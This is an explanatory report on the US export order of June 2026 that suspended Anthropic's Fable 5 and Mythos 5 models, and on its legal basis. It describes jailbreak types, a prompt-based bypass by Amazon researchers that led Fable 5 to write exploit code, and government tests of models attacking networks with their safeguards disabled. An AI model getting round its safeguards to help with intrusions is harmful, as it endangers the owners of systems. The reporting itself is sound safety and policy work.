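# Government access controls on frontier AI models: export orders, restricted access and the disclosure of security flaws

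## What is being controlled when a government restricts a frontier model?

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

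The order was an export control, a rule by which a government decides which goods and technology may leave the country and who may receive them. Familiar examples cover physical goods such as machine tools and computer chips. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, however, are frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability of their time, and people used them over the internet. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls against foreign access to such models.

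The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export rules for most commercial technology. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models and their protections.

### Weights, hosted access and computing power

A government that wants to restrict a model can take hold of it in three places.

One thing a government can control is the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model without asking its developer. Some developers let anyone download their weights, and nobody can recall them after that. A control on weights therefore depends on keeping them secret, and it stops being useful once somebody else publishes a model that is about as good. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how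 long that takes in computer security. In mid-2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI added that this was not a prediction of whether open models would match the latest jumps at the frontier.

Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models. It sells hosted access: a customer sends a request to servers that Anthropic or a cloud company runs, and gets an answer back. This leaves the developer with a great deal of control. It can turn a customer away, filter what goes in and out, keep records, and shut the whole thing down in an evening. The June order worked at this level. As quoted in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it covered access by any foreign national "whether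 inside or outside the United States", and it extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees. (US law can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export", so an export order can concern a company's staff at home.)

Weights and hosted access are not fully separate. A competitor can send a hosted model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says it has caught large-scale distillation attempts, and it fitted Fable 5 with a filter against them. Where distillation works, the competitor ends up with the weights of a model that is probably weaker than the original and without its protections.

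The third place a government can apply control is computing power. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and serving it to millions of people takes many more. BIS has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Such controls limit who can build or operate a model at scale. They act early but slowly, and they restrict a hospital's use of a chip as much as a criminal's. Their advantage is that chips can be counted. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry body of AI developers, similarly says that training compute is the easiest threshold for extra scrutiny to measure, but that more compute does not always mean more risk.

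### The models

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available, and only selected organisations got access. Its reason, set out in *Project Glasswing* (2026), was that models had become better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

On 9 June Anthropic released two more models. Fable 5 went on general sale, and Mythos 5 went to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. They are the same underlying model, as both Anthropic and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported at the time. They differ in their safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Fable 5 has extensive safeguards, some of which Anthropic removed for Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of Fable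 5 sessions never triggered the safeguard that hands a request to a weaker model, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

The public product, Fable 5, has the dangerous skill, but behind safeguards. Someone who removed those safeguards completely would have something close to Mythos 5, which is how a weakness in a commercial chatbot's filters could become a question of national security. Although the two models' weights are alike, a government that restricts Mythos 5 is limiting who may use the skill, whereas one that restricts Fable 5 is judging whether the safeguards are good enough.

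Some accounts confuse Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, or call both "Mythos". The Preview came out in April, and Mythos 5 replaced it in June at less than half the price. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to the Preview or somewhat stronger, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also describes the gain on security benchmarks as modest. The distinction matters because the June order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, while the British test results from that spring are for the Preview, so they are not scores for either model named in the order.

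### Safeguards, and how people get round them

Anthropic uses several layers of safeguards. It trains the model to decline dangerous requests, limits who may use certain versions, and reviews past traffic for patterns of misuse. It keeps all traffic for its Mythos-class models for 30 days, mainly for this review. Smaller AI systems called safety classifiers check each request and the model's reply, and step in when either looks dangerous. When a request to Fable 5 triggers a classifier, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

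What should trip it? Anthropic sorts security-related requests into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems; hiding from antivirus software | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Attacking a client's network with permission, to test it; writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can better tell who is asking |
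| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find; scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging; fixing known flaws; analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably an error |

The third entry is unusual because Anthropic blocks many requests that it does not think are very dangerous. It calls this a safety margin. A classifier makes mistakes near the boundary between what it blocks and what it allows, so Anthropic widened the blocked area so that most mistakes would involve harmless requests. It made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. As a result, programmers get refusals for ordinary work.

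A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. A user might break a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces or present it as a classroom exercise. The mildest jailbreaks get answers that were blocked only as a safety margin and would do little harm. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one, which developers fear most, unlocks a whole class of them.

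Most of the evidence on how well Fable 5's barrier held before release comes from Anthropic. It reported that outside hackers, working for rewards, found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but that AISI made progress towards one in a brief first look. AISI's result deserves some weight because in February 2026 it presented Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems then available. Anthropic says that probably no model can ever be jailbreak-proof, and that it aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough to catch.

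On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level abilities to the public. A week later it released Fable 5 and said the model's safeguards were robust enough for such a release. Neither post explains the change. The final tests may have taken place in between, or the earlier text may have been out of date when it appeared.

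### A flaw in the model and a flaw in other software

A jailbreak is easy to confuse with a software vulnerability, particularly because the June dispute involved both. A vulnerability is a flaw in an ordinary program that an attacker could use. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. OpenBSD's maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

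The OpenBSD flaw was unrelated to any AI model's safeguards. It predated such models, and the maintainers fixed it by changing OpenBSD's code. If someone had used a jailbreak to find the flaw with a public model, the model's developer would have needed to close the jailbreak, typically by training a better classifier, but OpenBSD would have stayed vulnerable until its maintainers patched it. Patching OpenBSD would not have stopped people from using the jailbreak to find flaws in other programs.

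### Why attackers and defenders want the same thing

If a model finds a flaw in a mail server's code, a maintainer can use the answer to write a patch, and an intruder can use the same answer to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. People in the field call such abilities dual use, and the Frontier Model Forum regards the use of language models in security as inherently dual use.

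This is hard for classifiers, which process text and can only infer who is behind it. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful cases in its high-risk group differ in who is doing the work and under what authority. Better filters can only partly solve this problem, so someone eventually has to decide which people get the unfiltered model. This is why arguments about AI and security keep turning into arguments about access.

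The case for generous access predates AI. Security researchers have long held that finding flaws and reporting them responsibly does more good than harm, because defenders learn what to fix. Anthropic invokes this tradition and notes that the US government has endorsed it. But the argument depends on defenders fixing flaws as fast as they are found. By 2 June Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and patching had become the bottleneck. Until a flaw is fixed, anyone else whose model can find it may be able to exploit it. Even after a patch is released, attackers can study it to identify the flaw and then attack machines that have not installed it.

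Project Glasswing is Anthropic's attempt to give defenders a head start. It began in April with large firms and foundations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, plus over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The partners use the restricted models to search their own systems and the open-source code they depend on for flaws, and increasingly to write the patches. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, with power, water and healthcare better represented than before. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, so the head start would last roughly that long. In October 2026 Anthropic moved the project's members into a broader verification programme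 with three levels of access.

Glasswing selects users by what they protect, whereas an order against foreign nationals excludes people by nationality. Glasswing may include a foreign water company's security team that the order would bar, and nationality alone would not bar an American criminal.

### How capable are they?

The best public evidence from outside the companies comes from AISI, which builds imitation company networks and lets models attack them. One of these tests, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a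 later version of the Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3. Anthropic's lead was therefore short, and restricting one company's model would not have kept this level of skill away from anyone for long.

That network was an easy target because it had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI then used a harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed each time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

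Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several qualifications to the result, most of them AISI's own. No human team was watching the network, one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so the test measured what the weights can do without the filters that users of the public service would encounter.

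GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. At that price, limiting computing power does little to prevent a single attack once a capable model is available, but it does affect who can train the model or run thousands of attacks at once. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided, and he expected comparably skilled open-weight models during 2027.

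## What happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026?

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June, and the government knew the date in advance. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that it had told officials about the release several times and that they did not object. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a person close to Anthropic who said that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times story, cites people who said that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested the model and approved it days before launch. It is unclear what "approval" meant here. President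 Trump's executive order of 2 June had asked companies to submit new models voluntarily and gave the government no official role in approving releases, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times story.

Officials had already threatened Anthropic with export controls about two weeks earlier. The White House told Axios that the company had given a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos (*They screwed us*, 2026). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. It also cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Some officials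 were therefore already considering export controls when Amazon's report arrived.

### How Amazon's report reached the government

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 in the days after its release. According to Anthropic, they found a way to prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

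Herrera and Nolan and the Financial Times agree that Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw first. Accounts differ on whether the government then heard about it almost by chance or asked for the information. Herrera and Nolan, relying on two sources familiar with Amazon, report that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Cai and Haslett (2026), in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap*, also date Jassy's warning to Thursday, but a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told them that the company was answering a request from the administration for feedback. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often seek its counsel on security risks and that it does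 not share the details.

The Financial Times dates Jassy's talks with officials to Friday instead. It may be referring to a later conversation, because Axios reported calls to senior officials on both Thursday evening and Friday morning. The Financial Times and Herrera and Nolan both report that Jassy was worried about frontier models in general, including those of other developers.

Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called officials. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that Amazon and five other companies testing the release had found a workaround. Neither outlet names the other companies. Anthropic said on 12 June that it understood the government had received one potential jailbreak, and its later timeline mentions only Amazon's report. Several firms may well have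 called the White House, but there is little evidence that six of them independently bypassed Fable 5's safeguards.

### Friday 12 June

By Friday morning the matter had reached senior White House officials. Cai and Haslett's government sources describe a meeting that included Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Officials then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and say they were told he was at a wellness retreat. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "absolutely false". A person close to Anthropic said officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes, and that the company offered other senior leaders in the meantime.

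That timing fits the New York Times story, in which officials called Anthropic at 1:15 pm Eastern and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. The Times attributes its account to people briefed on the discussions, without saying which side they were on. Axios' source at the company put the call at 1 pm. In both accounts, the government cited a national security concern without explaining it. But an official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model.

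According to these times, the 90-minute deadline expired more than two and a half hours before the government's letter arrived, so it applied to a request made by telephone. The letter took effect immediately.

Amodei took part in three calls that day with a changing group of about half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was narrow and less risky than a general jailbreak. A longer copy of the Politico story, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), adds that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". These details come from a senior White House official and two administration officials, all anonymous.

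Accounts differ on whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had until recently been the administration's AI czar, wrote on X the next day that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak and that "Dario refused". Sacks was relaying what others had told him. A person briefed on Amodei's conversations told the New York Times that Anthropic was happy to discuss the concerns, and a source close to the company told Fox Business that it never refused to fix anything. Officials also said that Amodei did not agree to take Fable 5 down that afternoon, which Anthropic's account does not contradict. Whether he was being stubborn or waiting for an explanation depends on how much the officials told him. By the time Anthropic published its statement that night, it had what it believed was the relevant report, so its complaint about missing details concerns what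 the government disclosed.

A White House official told Politico that the administration had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt it had "proof", while the New York Times' sources said that NSA officials were not involved in Friday's decision. Both accounts can be true, since the agency could have checked the findings without having a say in the response. The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump signed off on the restrictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026).

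### What the letter ordered

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick had signed the letter and addressed it to Amodei.

The Commerce Department did not publish the letter containing the order, and Just Security, a law and policy site, noted that the government had not disclosed its reason or legal basis either. Reporters obtained copies, however, and according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

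Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. The requirement included deemed exports, so it covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a repost of a trade-press article, reports that Anthropic had to apply through BIS' ordinary licensing website and that the requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it in another letter.

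The definition of "foreign person" matters a good deal to employees. The Harvard essay reads the export regulations as excluding both citizens and lawful permanent residents from the term. On that reading, a Canadian engineer with a green card could have kept using the models, while a colleague on a temporary work visa could not. The New York Times story, however, says the restrictions also covered green-card holders. Anthropic's statement uses the looser phrase "foreign national", which may explain some of the confusion.

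The letter relied on legal powers over emerging technology and over items that could be diverted to foreign military intelligence. Reuters, which had a copy, reported that officials feared military intelligence use in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Lutnick cited no facts to support this fear, and Bloomberg, working from the same letter, wrote that he gave no basis for saying the restrictions were necessary.

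A fear of foreign military intelligence also seems to have little to do with a jailbreak that Amazon found. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a motive that fits this fear better: officials suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Semafor could not establish which group, or how the White House knew. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company. The suspicion may have influenced the decision, but there is no public evidence for it.

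There is also no sign that the original order exempted any tester, partner or government agency. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes both letters but mentions exemptions only in the one of 26 June. The Financial Times reported a day or two after the order that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's "most advanced models", but it did not name the models, and the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. The licence requirement also did not apply to American citizens, who lost access for a different reason, so an agency whose users were American citizens needed no exemption.

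### From a nationality rule to a shutdown

To comply with the order while keeping its American customers, Anthropic would have had to identify which customers were foreign nationals. It already blocked access from China, but a customer's location doesn't establish their nationality. A company that sees only an account and an internet address can't easily tell a French consultant in Chicago from an American one. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order left no time to build one. Any mistake could have brought criminal penalties. Fable 5 was also sold through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so many of its users were customers of other companies.

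So Anthropic turned both models off for everyone. Software developer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and he published the log in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). The model replied at 9:57 pm Eastern, and at 9:59 he got an error message recommending Claude Opus 4.8. The log covers only one user's connection, but it agrees with press reports that access ended at about 10 pm. Fable 5 therefore kept running for more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

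The government may have wanted the models withdrawn for everyone. Earlier that day, officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw them altogether, and the executive order of 2 June contained no mechanism for stopping a release. According to a published summary of Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Lutnick told Amodei about the coming controls and explained that they were meant to end public access to the models. If Axios is right, the government used the rule about foreigners to bring about a general withdrawal, and this worked because Anthropic could not check users' passports.

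### Two weeks of negotiation

Lutnick spoke to Anthropic officials on Friday and planned to speak to them again on Saturday evening. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, had several conversations with Lutnick and Cairncross that weekend, according to Axios, and took a larger role as the talks became more technical. Senior technical staff arrived in Washington by Sunday and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, with Cairncross present.

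The government may not have decided what it wanted. A US official told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could end the dispute. But Herrera and Nolan, citing press accounts, report that officials insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts regard as impossible for any current model. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended with the controls still in place.

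On Thursday 18 June, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal, and Anthropic's head of international business told reporters in Seoul that he was "very confident" the models would return in the coming days. Herrera and Nolan found the models still offline that evening, and nine days later Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Fable 5 as "on track to return soon". Some web pages incorrectly state that access returned around 18 June, with nationality checks. Anthropic's own timeline mentions no restoration before 26 June and no nationality checks at any point.

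On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, this time addressing Brown as chief compute officer. Under the letter, quoted at length in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that over 100 US companies and federal agencies were approved.

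The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. For a few days, Anthropic's foreign employees could therefore use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence to use Fable 5, the public model.

The Commerce Department had said almost nothing on the record until then. In mid-June it declined to comment to Bloomberg and did not answer Reuters' questions about its legal authority. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* reported that an anonymous US official had confirmed to Bloomberg that the department sent the first letter. After the partial approval, a department spokesman told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Fortune (2026), that the department had "worked diligently" for two weeks to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security". He did not describe the flaw in that remark.

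### The lifting of the controls and the return

Lutnick withdrew the controls on Tuesday 30 June, in a letter to Brown and a post on X. In the post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited BIS' evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on Anthropic's own services on Wednesday 1 July, with the cloud companies' versions to follow as quickly as possible. Mythos 5 returned to fewer users, and Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still working with the government to restore access for the rest of its Glasswing partners, including those abroad, though it no longer needed a licence to serve them.

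Sources disagree about how long the restrictions lasted, mostly because they count different things. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports an 18-day standoff, measured from the order on 12 June to its withdrawal on 30 June. Fable 5's users waited until 1 July, 19 days after the order. The summary of Axios' account gives 20 days, which is right if both 12 June and 1 July are counted. The "two weeks" in Bove's headline is too short for Fable 5 but about right for the organisations that regained Mythos 5 after the letter of 26 June.

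## How can export law reach a model that stays on its developer's servers?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main US statute on exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS applies it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commodities, software and "technology". The statute defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item, as quoted in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). For example, a jet engine is a commodity, and the instructions for building one are technology.

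Many exports need no licence. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and whether a listed item needs a licence depends largely on its destination. Under separate rules in Part 744 of the EAR, even an unlisted item can need a licence because of who will receive it or what they will do with it. Lutnick used Part 744 against the two Claude models.

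Sending an item out of the United States is an export. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and passing it to someone else within the same foreign country is an in-country transfer. Under the deemed-export rule, in section 734.13 of the EAR, the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If an American chip company shows controlled design files to a Chinese engineer in its Texas office, that counts as an export to China.

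### How a letter binds one company

BIS can send a single company an is-informed letter requiring it to get a licence for particular items or recipients, starting at once. An agency normally makes a new rule by publishing a draft, taking comments and issuing a final version that applies to everyone. BIS can skip these steps because the EAR already give it the power to send such letters. A competitor that gets no letter has no new duty, even if it sells much the same product.

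BIS has used these letters particularly for chips. It sent them to Nvidia as recently as 2025 about sales to China, according to a second law-firm analysis, in Mondaq (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the letters usually concern specific trading partners and that broader public restrictions often follow. Just Security found no precedent for a letter like the one in June, which covered every foreign national in the world.

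Just Security, writing before the letter became public, described the version of this power that concerns weapons of mass destruction. Lutnick used a different version. Mayer Brown, Harvard Law Review and HEAL Security all cite section 744.22(b) of the EAR and 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of ECRA, as his authority.

Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis, but it knows of no earlier case in which BIS based a licence requirement for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, on such a concern. The government could answer that a Chinese agency could easily buy access through a front company elsewhere. That would be a good reason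 to check foreign customers carefully, but a weaker one for cutting off a Canadian programmer. Lutnick did not make this argument in the letter.

Section 4817(b)(1) allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The section's own example of an interim control, informing a person that they need a licence, helps the government. But the section applies only to technologies that agencies have already identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick in a letter whether he had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk and asked whether other models had the same abilities.

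### What a user of hosted access receives

Users of Fable 5 receive its answers but not its weights. Before June, BIS did not regard this kind of access as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that a company can let foreigners use software over the internet without exporting it, as long as the company does not hand over the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies widely relied on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website at the end of June 2026. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because a release must reveal something of the technology itself.

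Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, first considers whether access to a model could be an export because of what the model outputs. The EAR already cover some equipment and software for carrying out cyberattacks. If a model outputs the information needed to develop or use such equipment or software, that information may itself be controlled technology. The provider has clearly released it once it appears on the user's screen.

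This argument works for some answers, but not for a corrected spreadsheet formula. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government must also argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, accepts that a blanket ban might be justifiable as a precaution, but points out that it would rest on a fact the two sides dispute. The Harvard essay is more sceptical. Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the models by name and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build or use. And an answer the model has not yet written is at most potential access.

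The government could also argue that selling a foreign laboratory access to a model might amount to gradually transferring the model itself, if the laboratory can copy it by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. This argument would be awkward for Anthropic to dispute because the company has itself complained about distillation.

The Harvard essay replies with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code and turn it into object code, which computers run. A determined engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source. Yet the EAR exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, so the possibility of laborious extraction does not seem to be enough for a release. But distillation may be easier than reverse engineering, and the exclusion only helps with foreigners inside the United States, since sending object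 code abroad is still an ordinary export. For users abroad, Anthropic would have to rely on BIS' cloud opinions and on the fact that it sent them no code.

Anthropic could also have invoked section 734.7, which excludes widely disseminated software from the EAR. The Harvard essay calls this defence plausible, but it looks weak because Anthropic sold access to Fable 5 widely and never distributed the software.

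Mayer Brown also questions whether a model is "technology" at all. If Lutnick meant to control the models themselves, rather than their weights or source code, this was a first for the Commerce Department. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the firm traces that wording to at least 1996, long before anyone sold access to a language model.

Rozenshtein's point about outputs is probably the government's best argument. It would support a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent, perhaps one covering exploit code and similar material.

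### A request from California

Suppose an Indian engineer works for a software company in San Jose on a temporary visa. She uses the company's coding tool to ask Fable 5 to fix a bug in a payment program. Her request goes to a server in Oregon, which sends back corrected code.

Nothing has left the country, so the only possible export is a deemed export to India. She received neither the weights nor the program that runs the model, and the deemed-export rule would not apply to the program even if she had received it as object code. She did receive the corrected code, but that is controlled technology only if the payment program is itself a controlled item. On the view BIS had taken since 2009, nobody exported anything. Under Lutnick's order, however, Anthropic needed a licence before it let her use the model, whatever she wanted to ask.

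Suppose she gets past Fable 5's safeguards and the model gives her working code for a controlled hacking tool. The weights are still in Oregon, but she now has information that may well be controlled technology. On Rozenshtein's argument, Anthropic has made a deemed export to India. An American colleague who wrote the same code and gave it to her would have made one too.

The answer also changes with her employer and her location:

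- If Anthropic employed her and she could open the weights, that would probably be a release of technology, according to the Harvard essay. Rozenshtein also calls weights the cleanest fit for export law, though he warns that a control on them could shut out some of the researchers whom a company needs to fix a flaw.

- If she moved to Toronto, the answers would cross a border and the government would not need the deemed-export rule. But it would still have to show that what crossed the border was a controlled item.

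Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have to control direct logins to a restricted model and also any internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to it. An engineer who uses such a tool may not know which model it uses.

### The control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) once controlled model weights explicitly. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The rule also added an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of what BIS called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". A closed-weight model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. The entry applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

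With 4E091, BIS was trying to stop copies of model weights from leaving the country. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), cloud companies could face liability for aiding a violation, and were supposed to ask whether a customer intended to export a model and, if necessary, apply for a licence. The entry did not apply to someone in Paris who only asked an American company's model a question, because that person received no weights.

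The control never had much practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of its requirements, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would formally rescind it later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both describe the rule as already rescinded by June 2026, but it was still in the regulations then. BIS did not remove 4E091 and a companion rule on weights produced abroad until November 2026.

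When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, export regulations still included an unenforced control on the weights of closed models. He does not appear to have used it. It would have restricted Anthropic's foreign employees with access to the weights, but not customers who used Fable 5 over the internet.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS removed 4E091 through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. Its title, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", might suggest that BIS had settled the question from June. In fact the rule mainly concerns chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives its purpose as preventing companies from getting round chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the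 administration's term for AI.)

The rule took effect on 19 November. Its new section 744.24 requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if the sender knows they are going to a data centre that provides a lot of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing capacity. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, rates about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Operators can't avoid it by spreading the chips over several linked sites, because the threshold applies to the sites' combined total.

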